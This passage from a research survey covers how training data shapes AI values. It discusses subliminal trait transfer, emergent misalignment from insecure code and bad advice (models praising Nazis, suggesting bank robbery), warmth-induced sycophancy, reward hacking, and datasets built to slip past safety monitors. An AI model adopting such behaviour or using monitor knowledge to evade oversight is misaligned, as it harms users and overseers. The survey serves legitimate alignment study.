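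A narrow filter for dangerous knowledge misses some of it, while a broad one also removes useful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a filter that removed only biology articles from Wikipedia with one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. One remedy is to work on single tokens instead of whole documents, as Coalson's team did with toxic text and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) does with unwanted capabilities. Filtering may also be more effective in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models.

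A filtered model can also use information it is given. When O'Brien's team put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, so filtering offers little protection if the model can search the web for the missing facts.

Some text affects both a model's knowledge and its behavior. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers who add documents about well-behaved AIs might still want to remove detailed discussions of how monitors read a model's reasoning, since these could help a model detect when people are watching.

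## Can data that passes expert review teach the wrong values?

In several experiments, models learned odd preferences or bad conduct from data in which a careful reader would have found little or nothing wrong. This matters because developers who remove bad text or add good text usually judge it by reading it, which works only if readers can see what a text will teach.

### A preference hidden in numbers

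In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

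When the teacher favored wolves, the share of students' answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50%. It reached 98% for a student trained and tested with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The same student mentioned wolves in only 13% of answers without a system prompt, and in fewer than 1% with a prompt that called it Qwen, its real name. A developer who tested it with the wrong prompt would have missed the preference.

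An expert could check all 10,000 lists of numbers and find nothing to object to. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning, which developers do use as training data. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way as a fondness for wolves.

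### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. They explained this with a mathematical argument. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. The teacher's answers to number prompts then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ lists how fast each output changes with each parameter. One training step towards the teacher's answers, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

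$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and it moves the student closer if the trait affects the numbers at all.

In an invented example, the number output responds to two parameters at rates of 1 and 2, and learning to love cats changed the teacher's parameters by 0.3 and 0.1. The teacher's output therefore shifts by 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a student with the same starting point changes its parameters by 0.05 and 0.10, both in the teacher's direction. The overlap with the teacher's changes is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.025. In a student with a different starting point, the rates might be −1 and 2. The same shift in output would change its parameters by −0.05 and 0.10, moving it slightly away from the teacher, with an overlap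 of −0.005.

The argument covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested longer training on a network for handwritten digits, and its results suggest that the alignment can last.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They trained many pairs of 160-million-parameter Pythia models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control student and, among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

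| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Using a teacher model from a different family than the student looks like a partial safeguard. It may offer less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In that setting, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were the same model.

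### What carries the preference

Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar one. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference. These directions also explain why some traits don't spread. For four of the 16 animals tested on one model, adding the animal's direction to the activations never made the model name the animal, and students didn't learn that preference from the numbers either. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 30 students moved an average of 26% of the way along their teachers' directions.

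The signal may lie in how often numbers appear across the whole dataset, which a reader can't notice by looking at one list at a time. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal, which suggests that the signal depends on the order of the numbers. But Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in ordinary sequences with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

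It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Demonstrations of the effect usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model. Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but they still give developers a reason to check which model wrote their data, as Kutasov's team did when it avoided using demonstrations from the more misaligned Opus 4.

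### Insecure code and the character who would write it

Review can also fail when the flaw is visible but looks minor. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant always supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A reviewer who checked only whether the code ran would have approved much of it, though a security expert would have rejected it.

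The effect also occurs outside code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on wrong answers in many narrow subjects, one subject per model. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers had no such effect. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong information or vulnerable code during reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment.

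To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers than on right ones. In ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding the feature to a normal model's activations produced misaligned responses, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced them. So the model seems to learn less about cars than about what sort of character would give such advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account, finding that the persona structure exists before any bad fine-tuning and that removing it from the activations during fine-tuning prevents broad misalignment.

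### The same code for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), these models didn't become broadly misaligned. The code had the same flaws, but the request gave a good reason for including them.

Likelihoods explain the difference, much as they did for refusals that fit several motives. The invented probabilities below represent how often each kind of assistant would write the insecure code.

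| Request | Careful assistant | Malicious assistant | Evidence for malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary web form | 1% | 50% | 50 to 1 |
| An example of a flaw for a security class | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |

Insecure code is strong evidence about the assistant's character in the first case and no evidence in the second. What the example teaches therefore depends partly on the request, and a reviewer who sees only the code can't rate it. Similarly, an accurate recipe for a poison could be a good answer to a toxicologist and a terrible one to somebody planning a murder.

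However, a legitimate reason doesn't make the data entirely safe. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on the educational version became misaligned when test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. In inoculation prompting, which uses a similar idea, developers add a line to training prompts that permits behaviour such as reward hacking. Adding the line prevented misalignment on standard questions, but in several experiments the same line triggered misalignment when it appeared in a test prompt. Prompts with a similar form could also trigger it, even if they had the opposite meaning.

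### Kind answers that led to more mistakes

In both of those cases, something was wrong with the teacher or the answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with the common goal of making a model warmer. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They compared 50 random rewrites with the originals, then fine-tuned five models on the full set of rewrites.

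The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The table shows how much higher their error rates were.

| Question | Difference in error rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.4 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

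For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it is London. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such false beliefs.

Standard tests would have missed most of this. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates changed little or fell, so fine-tuning in itself wasn't the cause.

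The researchers suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model has learned from human text that warmth and agreement go together. Training it to be warmer would then also make it agree more. If so, even flawless rewrites could cause the problem. But the check covered only 50 rewrites, so some of the others could have softened a correction, and the cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth.

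Training for values other than warmth can also have side effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) selected preference pairs in which only one response expressed a given value and trained eight open models to prefer that response. They tested 15 values, ranging from honesty and fairness to deception. Training for each of the 15 made the models more validating and sycophantic, while training for positive values also made them safer. Some of the shared effect may come from the four public datasets that supplied all the pairs, since such datasets can reward unintended features. The labels were also imperfect, as human annotators recognised the intended value in about 77% of the responses on average, but in only 38% for empathy.

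### Predicting how one value affects another

Side effects would matter less if developers could foresee them. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured them on a large scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026). They drew 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, including honest feedback on creative work, respect for a user's choices and attention to signs of distress. They trained separate models on single values and tested how each model treated all the other values.

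For DPO, they collected 4,000 preference pairs for each of the 49 values that public datasets covered well enough. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated 5,000 example conversations per value. They ran both kinds of training on four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

To test the models, the team wrote scenarios in which two of the values called for different actions. After quality checks, 11,188 scenarios remained. A language model judged how well each response followed a given value, and the average over all scenarios involving that value gave a score between 0 and 1. If the base model scores $a$ on value $v_2$ and the model trained on value $v_1$ scores $a'$, the effect of $v_1$ on $v_2$ is

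$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

In an invented example, a base model scores 0.60 on honest feedback about creative work. After training on attention to distress, it scores 0.45, perhaps because it now praises weak poems by unhappy users. The team's formula gives an effect of (0.45 − 0.60)/0.60 = −0.25, so this training has removed a quarter of the model's adherence to honest feedback. If the score had risen to 0.70 instead, the effect would be (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement.

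Calculating this for every pair of trained and tested values gives a 49-by-66 table, which the researchers call a generalisation matrix. For the smaller Qwen model after DPO, the average effect on the intended value was 0.33. The average size of the effect on other values, whether good or bad, was 0.18, more than half as large. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another. Since every scenario sets two values against each other, the test may show more conflict than ordinary conversations would.

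The team then tried to predict these effects without looking at the trained models. They used a standard language tool to measure how similar the values' written descriptions were, but this similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the matrix, making it almost useless for prediction. The same tool predicted the effects much better when applied to example responses that followed or violated each value.

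The best methods for predicting how training on one value would affect another used the model's internal activations. For one of them, the base model wrote responses that supported a value and others that opposed it. The difference between its average activations on the two sets gave a direction for that value, and the researchers based their predictions on how similar two values' directions were. The best methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45. The maximum possible was about 0.89 rather than 1, because similarity is symmetric, while training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty.

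A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, so it could help a developer decide which side effects to test first but can't replace the tests. Small training runs may be more informative. Liu and colleagues compared the matrices of the smaller and larger models in each family and found correlations between 0.87 and 0.93 when the training method was the same. Correlations between the two methods on the same small model were lower, at roughly 0.65 to 0.7, so a trial should use the training method the developer plans to use.

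The activation directions also helped predict how well several values work together. The team trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated the values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models trained on values with more similar activation directions were better at returning to those values, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict the result.

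### Reading a dataset for signs of trouble

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI models can tell from a dataset whether training on it will cause harm. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Forecasters read a sample of the data and estimated the chance that training on it would clearly increase a given kind of misbehaviour.

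Leading models that only read the examples predicted harm about as well as guessing. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0%. A more structured method was right 69.7% of the time. It used an AI auditor to search the whole dataset and rate how consistently and broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined those ratings with how common each kind of misbehaviour was in earlier runs and how prone the model being trained already was to it. This method also beat a simple forecaster that used the results of training weaker models on the same data. Developers therefore have reason for some caution about small trials, at least when they want to know whether a dataset will cross a threshold for harm.

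Most people who review data would use something closer to the first method than the second. But these forecasters were AI models, and Chen and colleagues had designed many of the bad examples to get past an automated safety monitor, so the results don't show how well a human expert would do.

### How small a share of bad data matters

In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, about 22% of the test cases showed a clear increase in misbehaviour. The team had built many of the datasets to cause harm, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often ordinary data causes misbehaviour. For the more realistic datasets, they mixed harmful examples into two real fine-tuning collections, so that 10% to 50% of the examples were harmful.

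Dubiński and colleagues tested what happens when good data outnumbers bad. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models general questions, first normally and then with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Share of insecure code | Instruction to format as code | GPT-4o misaligned | GPT-4.1 misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | No | under 0.4% | at most about 2.1% |
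| 20% | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Adding good data mostly hid the problem. The models still showed some misalignment when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes contained poison, and all of those were for fish. The model answered general questions normally, but gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user who was bored on a fishing trip. This fits the earlier result by Baines and colleagues, in which a few contrary examples outweighed a large set of documents.

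Spreading the bad examples over more subjects may not help either. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which tested only one model, the same amount of bad data did more damage when it covered more topics. This is probably because a bad character explains bad examples across many subjects better than ignorance of any one subject does.

Repairing a model afterwards can look easier than it is. OpenAI needed only 120 examples of secure code to reduce a model's misalignment score to zero on its test questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on 10,000 helpful conversations, and the models then passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code. Secure code may work better than general conversation because it corrects the behaviour in the setting where the model learned it.

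### What review still catches

Checking answers for mistakes removes the best-established cause of emergent misalignment. The insecure code, the bad car advice and the poisoned recipes all contain errors a specialist could find, and training on correct versions of similar material didn't cause misalignment. The reviewer needs to know the subject and see the whole conversation, including the request.

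Sorting examples into good and bad may still be too crude. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced emergent misalignment back to individual examples and concluded that these two categories miss important differences between examples. Chen and colleagues gave a classifier their forecaster's ratings along with the text, and it found harmful examples that both OpenAI's fine-tuning filter and the same classifier without the ratings had missed. When they used it to remove examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations, models trained on the remaining data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on everything, but behaved little better in open-ended conversations.

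## What is left for experts to judge?

Measuring a dataset's effect on a model can catch problems that reviewers miss, but someone has to choose the target of the measurement first. Engstrom and colleagues had to choose LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy as targets before DsDm could rank any pages. Choosing the target is most of the problem when the aim is to teach values.

### Making the target explicit

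In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) argue that every method of selecting data has a target, even if nobody states it. Researchers try a filter, train a model, look at its benchmark scores and revise the filter. The reference set behind the best *DataComp-LM* dataset came from this kind of trial and error. Mizrahi's team instead directly selected web pages that resembled benchmark questions.

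The researchers took example questions from ten standard benchmarks, separate from the questions they would test on. They converted these questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that are close together when two texts are similar. For each question, they ranked all the documents by similarity, then gave each document a score based on its best rank. They trained a small classifier to recognise the top-scoring tenth and used it to filter the whole web collection.

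Across more than 500 models, this method matched the *DataComp-LM* filter's accuracy on the ten benchmarks with 2.1 times less computing power (1.8 times less on one web collection and 2.5 on another). Engstrom and colleagues had found that text similar to the target questions rarely beat random text, so how the matching is done seems to matter. In one comparison, scoring documents by their single best match gave an average of 62.2, compared with 58.2 for scoring them by their average similarity to all the questions.

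The team also tested larger models on 39 other benchmarks and trained a model on text selected to resemble those instead.

| How the team chose the text | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| *DataComp-LM* filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model that did best on the ten standard benchmarks did worst on the others, even though those ten cover general knowledge, common sense and language. The effects were stronger in smaller training runs that targeted one benchmark at a time, as the next table shows. Random guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25.

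| Benchmark targeted | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 50.8 | 25.3 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 61.5 | 15.6 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 59.9 | 40.4 |

All of these models learned from the same web collection, filtered by the same method, so the differences between them come from the choice of target. A broad target is safer than a narrow one. As the team added more of the 39 benchmarks to the target, scores on the ten it had left out barely changed over the first five additions, then rose steadily.

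### Whose writing the filters keep

Filters also score some people's writing higher than others'. Gururangan and colleagues found that a GPT-3-style filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and urban areas, though each effect was fairly small. With the other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. These advantages often occur together, so the total difference between a rich city district and a poor rural one was larger. School and neighbourhood characteristics still explained only about 14% of the variation between newspapers.

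The filter scored articles from unreliable news outlets about as highly as articles from reliable ones, which makes this preference harder to defend on grounds of accuracy. Its scores for essays from an English exam varied far more with the question than with the examiners' grade. It also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

Later filters repeat some of this bias. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to see whose writing ten quality and language filters removed. Quality filters slightly favoured people in more prestigious occupations, and several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. But they found no significant link between filtering and a country's wealth, and the filters generally favoured pages by individuals over those by organisations, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.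 Wettig and colleagues found that selecting for writing style reduced the share of pages by people who called themselves YouTubers or hackers.

The evidence on dialect is more consistent. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English typical of white Americans. Their software detected African American Language in 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb documents and in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. These shares are rough, because human annotators disagreed with more than half of the detections they checked in another collection. The bias also appears after pretraining. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately when the text was in African American Language.

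Quality classifiers also still favour an encyclopaedic style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three recent classifiers, including the one behind FineWeb-Edu, each gave the rewritten pages a higher average score. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages passed the usual threshold only after the rewrite.

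Filters for harmful content raise a similar problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A list of banned sexual terms flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two students who reviewed a sample would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases on which the filters disagreed.

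Measuring usefulness doesn't automatically correct these biases. Deas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks that guide data selection are unlikely to contain African American Language. A filter could therefore remove all of it from the training data without lowering a benchmark score.

### Judging principles and outcomes

Values have no agreed benchmark, unlike arithmetic. Thoughtful people disagree, for example, about how much a doctor should tell a frightened patient at once. Any test also becomes less informative when developers use it to select data, as Anthropic found when it trained models on imitations of its blackmail test.

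There is a good case for experts spending less time judging single examples and more time writing principles, designing test situations and checking how trained models behave. The preference for wolves and the warm models' mistakes were easier to find in the models' answers than in the training data. A written principle can also improve thousands of examples at once, as the constitution did for Claude's advice. Experts still need to check single examples for errors such as insecure code.

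One way to turn such judgments into training is to have experts write criteria for a good answer. MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, has detailed criteria for each dilemma, such as whether a response considers everyone affected. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues turned these into a reward for reinforcement learning:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{w_i>0}w_i\,j_i}{\sum_{w_i>0}w_i}-\frac{\sum_{w_i<0}|w_i|\,j_i}{\sum_{w_i<0}|w_i|}$$

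Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, which is negative for faults, and $j_i$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A response that earns 6 of 10 possible points for merits and loses 1 of 4 possible points for faults scores 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. The best training method raised one model's average from 0.37 to 0.67. So a model can learn to satisfy the criteria, but a response can only get credit for considerations that the people who wrote the criteria thought of.

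### When written principles conflict

Principles can contradict each other, and a careful reader may not notice until a particular case exposes the conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such cases. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

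Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. An AI judge scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. In more than 70,000 cases, the models differed widely.

The researchers then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the version of OpenAI's Model Spec in force at the time. All five broke the spec in 0.7% of the cases where they largely agreed, and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may not allow a good one. For example, the spec told models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricted risky information. A model may be unable to do both when someone who might be a researcher asks for such information.

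Even deciding whether an answer followed the spec was difficult. Three AI judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the same principle differently. People might have agreed more, but the study had no human judges. In a shorter account published by Anthropic (2025), the researchers add that models may also differ because of their pretraining data, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that a spec is at fault. Stress tests can find the cases that experts should discuss, but they don't settle which principle should take priority.

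### Values that an average hides

If developers keep any data that raises the average score, their model may lose values that few people hold or few questions test. Suppose 2% of a test concerns the customs of a small religious community, and a model scores 80% both on those questions and on the rest. A new dataset cuts its score on the community's customs to 40% and raises its score on the other questions to 81%. The average still rises, from 80% to about 80.2%, so the developer adopts the dataset.

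Preference data can lose such values even earlier, when the responses that people will compare are written. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. The answers that 21 language models wrote in English covered the preferences of only 41% of people, and mostly reflected secular values and an emphasis on self-expression.

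Annotators for preference datasets usually choose among several answers that a model has written independently. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four such answers included none that reflected traditional values, or none that emphasized economic and physical security. Asking a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on comparisons between these answers learned the intended values well, while models fine-tuned on comparisons between independently written answers hardly changed.

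The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset keeps each person's choice instead of merging them into a majority vote. Developers can therefore see where groups disagree, but they still have to decide whether a model should adapt to each user, present several views or follow the majority.

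A good test result isn't enough to settle that decision. Two rules for how a chatbot discusses abortion might do equally well on every test, yet people could reasonably refuse a rule they had no say in. A panel of ethicists can't consent for them, and educated people's standards tend to favour writing like their own, as with the school newspapers. Experts can explain what each option would lead to, but the choice should involve the people it affects.

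### Paying people to write the reasoning

Most of the successful training data about values described so far came from AI models, which may draw on fewer values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit users' moral explanations of 1,618 personal dilemmas from a forum there with those of language models. The ten most common values made up 35.2% of people's mentions of values and 81.6% of the models'. Autonomy made up 5.5% of people's mentions and 22.3% of the models'. The gap between models and people was widest on the dilemmas that divided people most.

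That comparison is about what the texts contain, so it doesn't show that training on the human ones would produce a better model. Prompting models with sets of values that people tend to raise on a topic also made their text 13.1% more varied. The experiments on MoReBench give another reason for doubt. A training method designed to preserve several kinds of high-scoring answer reached 0.60, below the best ordinary method's 0.67, though it beat two other ordinary methods. But MoReBench scores one answer at a time, so a model could do well while always reasoning from the same few values.

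In *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (November 2026), testingthewaters proposed that AI companies pay scholars and moralists from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard cases. Contributors would also play the assistant in long conversations, each from their own ethical position. The post reports no experiment, but suggests collecting perhaps two gigabytes of text or more and holding some back for testing.

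Two gigabytes is roughly 330 million English words. If writers finished 500 words an hour and were paid the same $28 to $90 an hour as Community Alignment's annotators, writing it all would cost about $19 million to $60 million. A trial could be much smaller. Kutasov's team needed only three million tokens of advice, which would cost roughly $130,000 to $400,000 to write at the same rates.

A fair trial would use the same dilemmas, the same amount of text and the same starting model for four training sets.

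| Who writes the answers | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Scholars from several traditions | The proposal itself |
| A model, with ordinary instructions | Whether the scholars' writing helps at all |
| A model, asked to reason within each tradition | Whether better instructions can supply the same variety |
| The scholars, with a model rewording their answers | Whether the benefit comes from their ideas or their wording |

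The last set matters because Chandra and colleagues found that a student model learned more from human solutions to maths problems after another model had paraphrased them. People other than the contributors should write the test dilemmas, since a model might otherwise score well by picking up the contributors' style. Members of each tradition could then judge whether the model reasons about their values fairly, with a separate score for each group. The tests should also include tasks in which the model uses tools, and should be run after the further training that a released model would receive. If a model instructed to reason within each tradition produced equally useful data, the scholars' time would be better spent writing the tests and judging the results.
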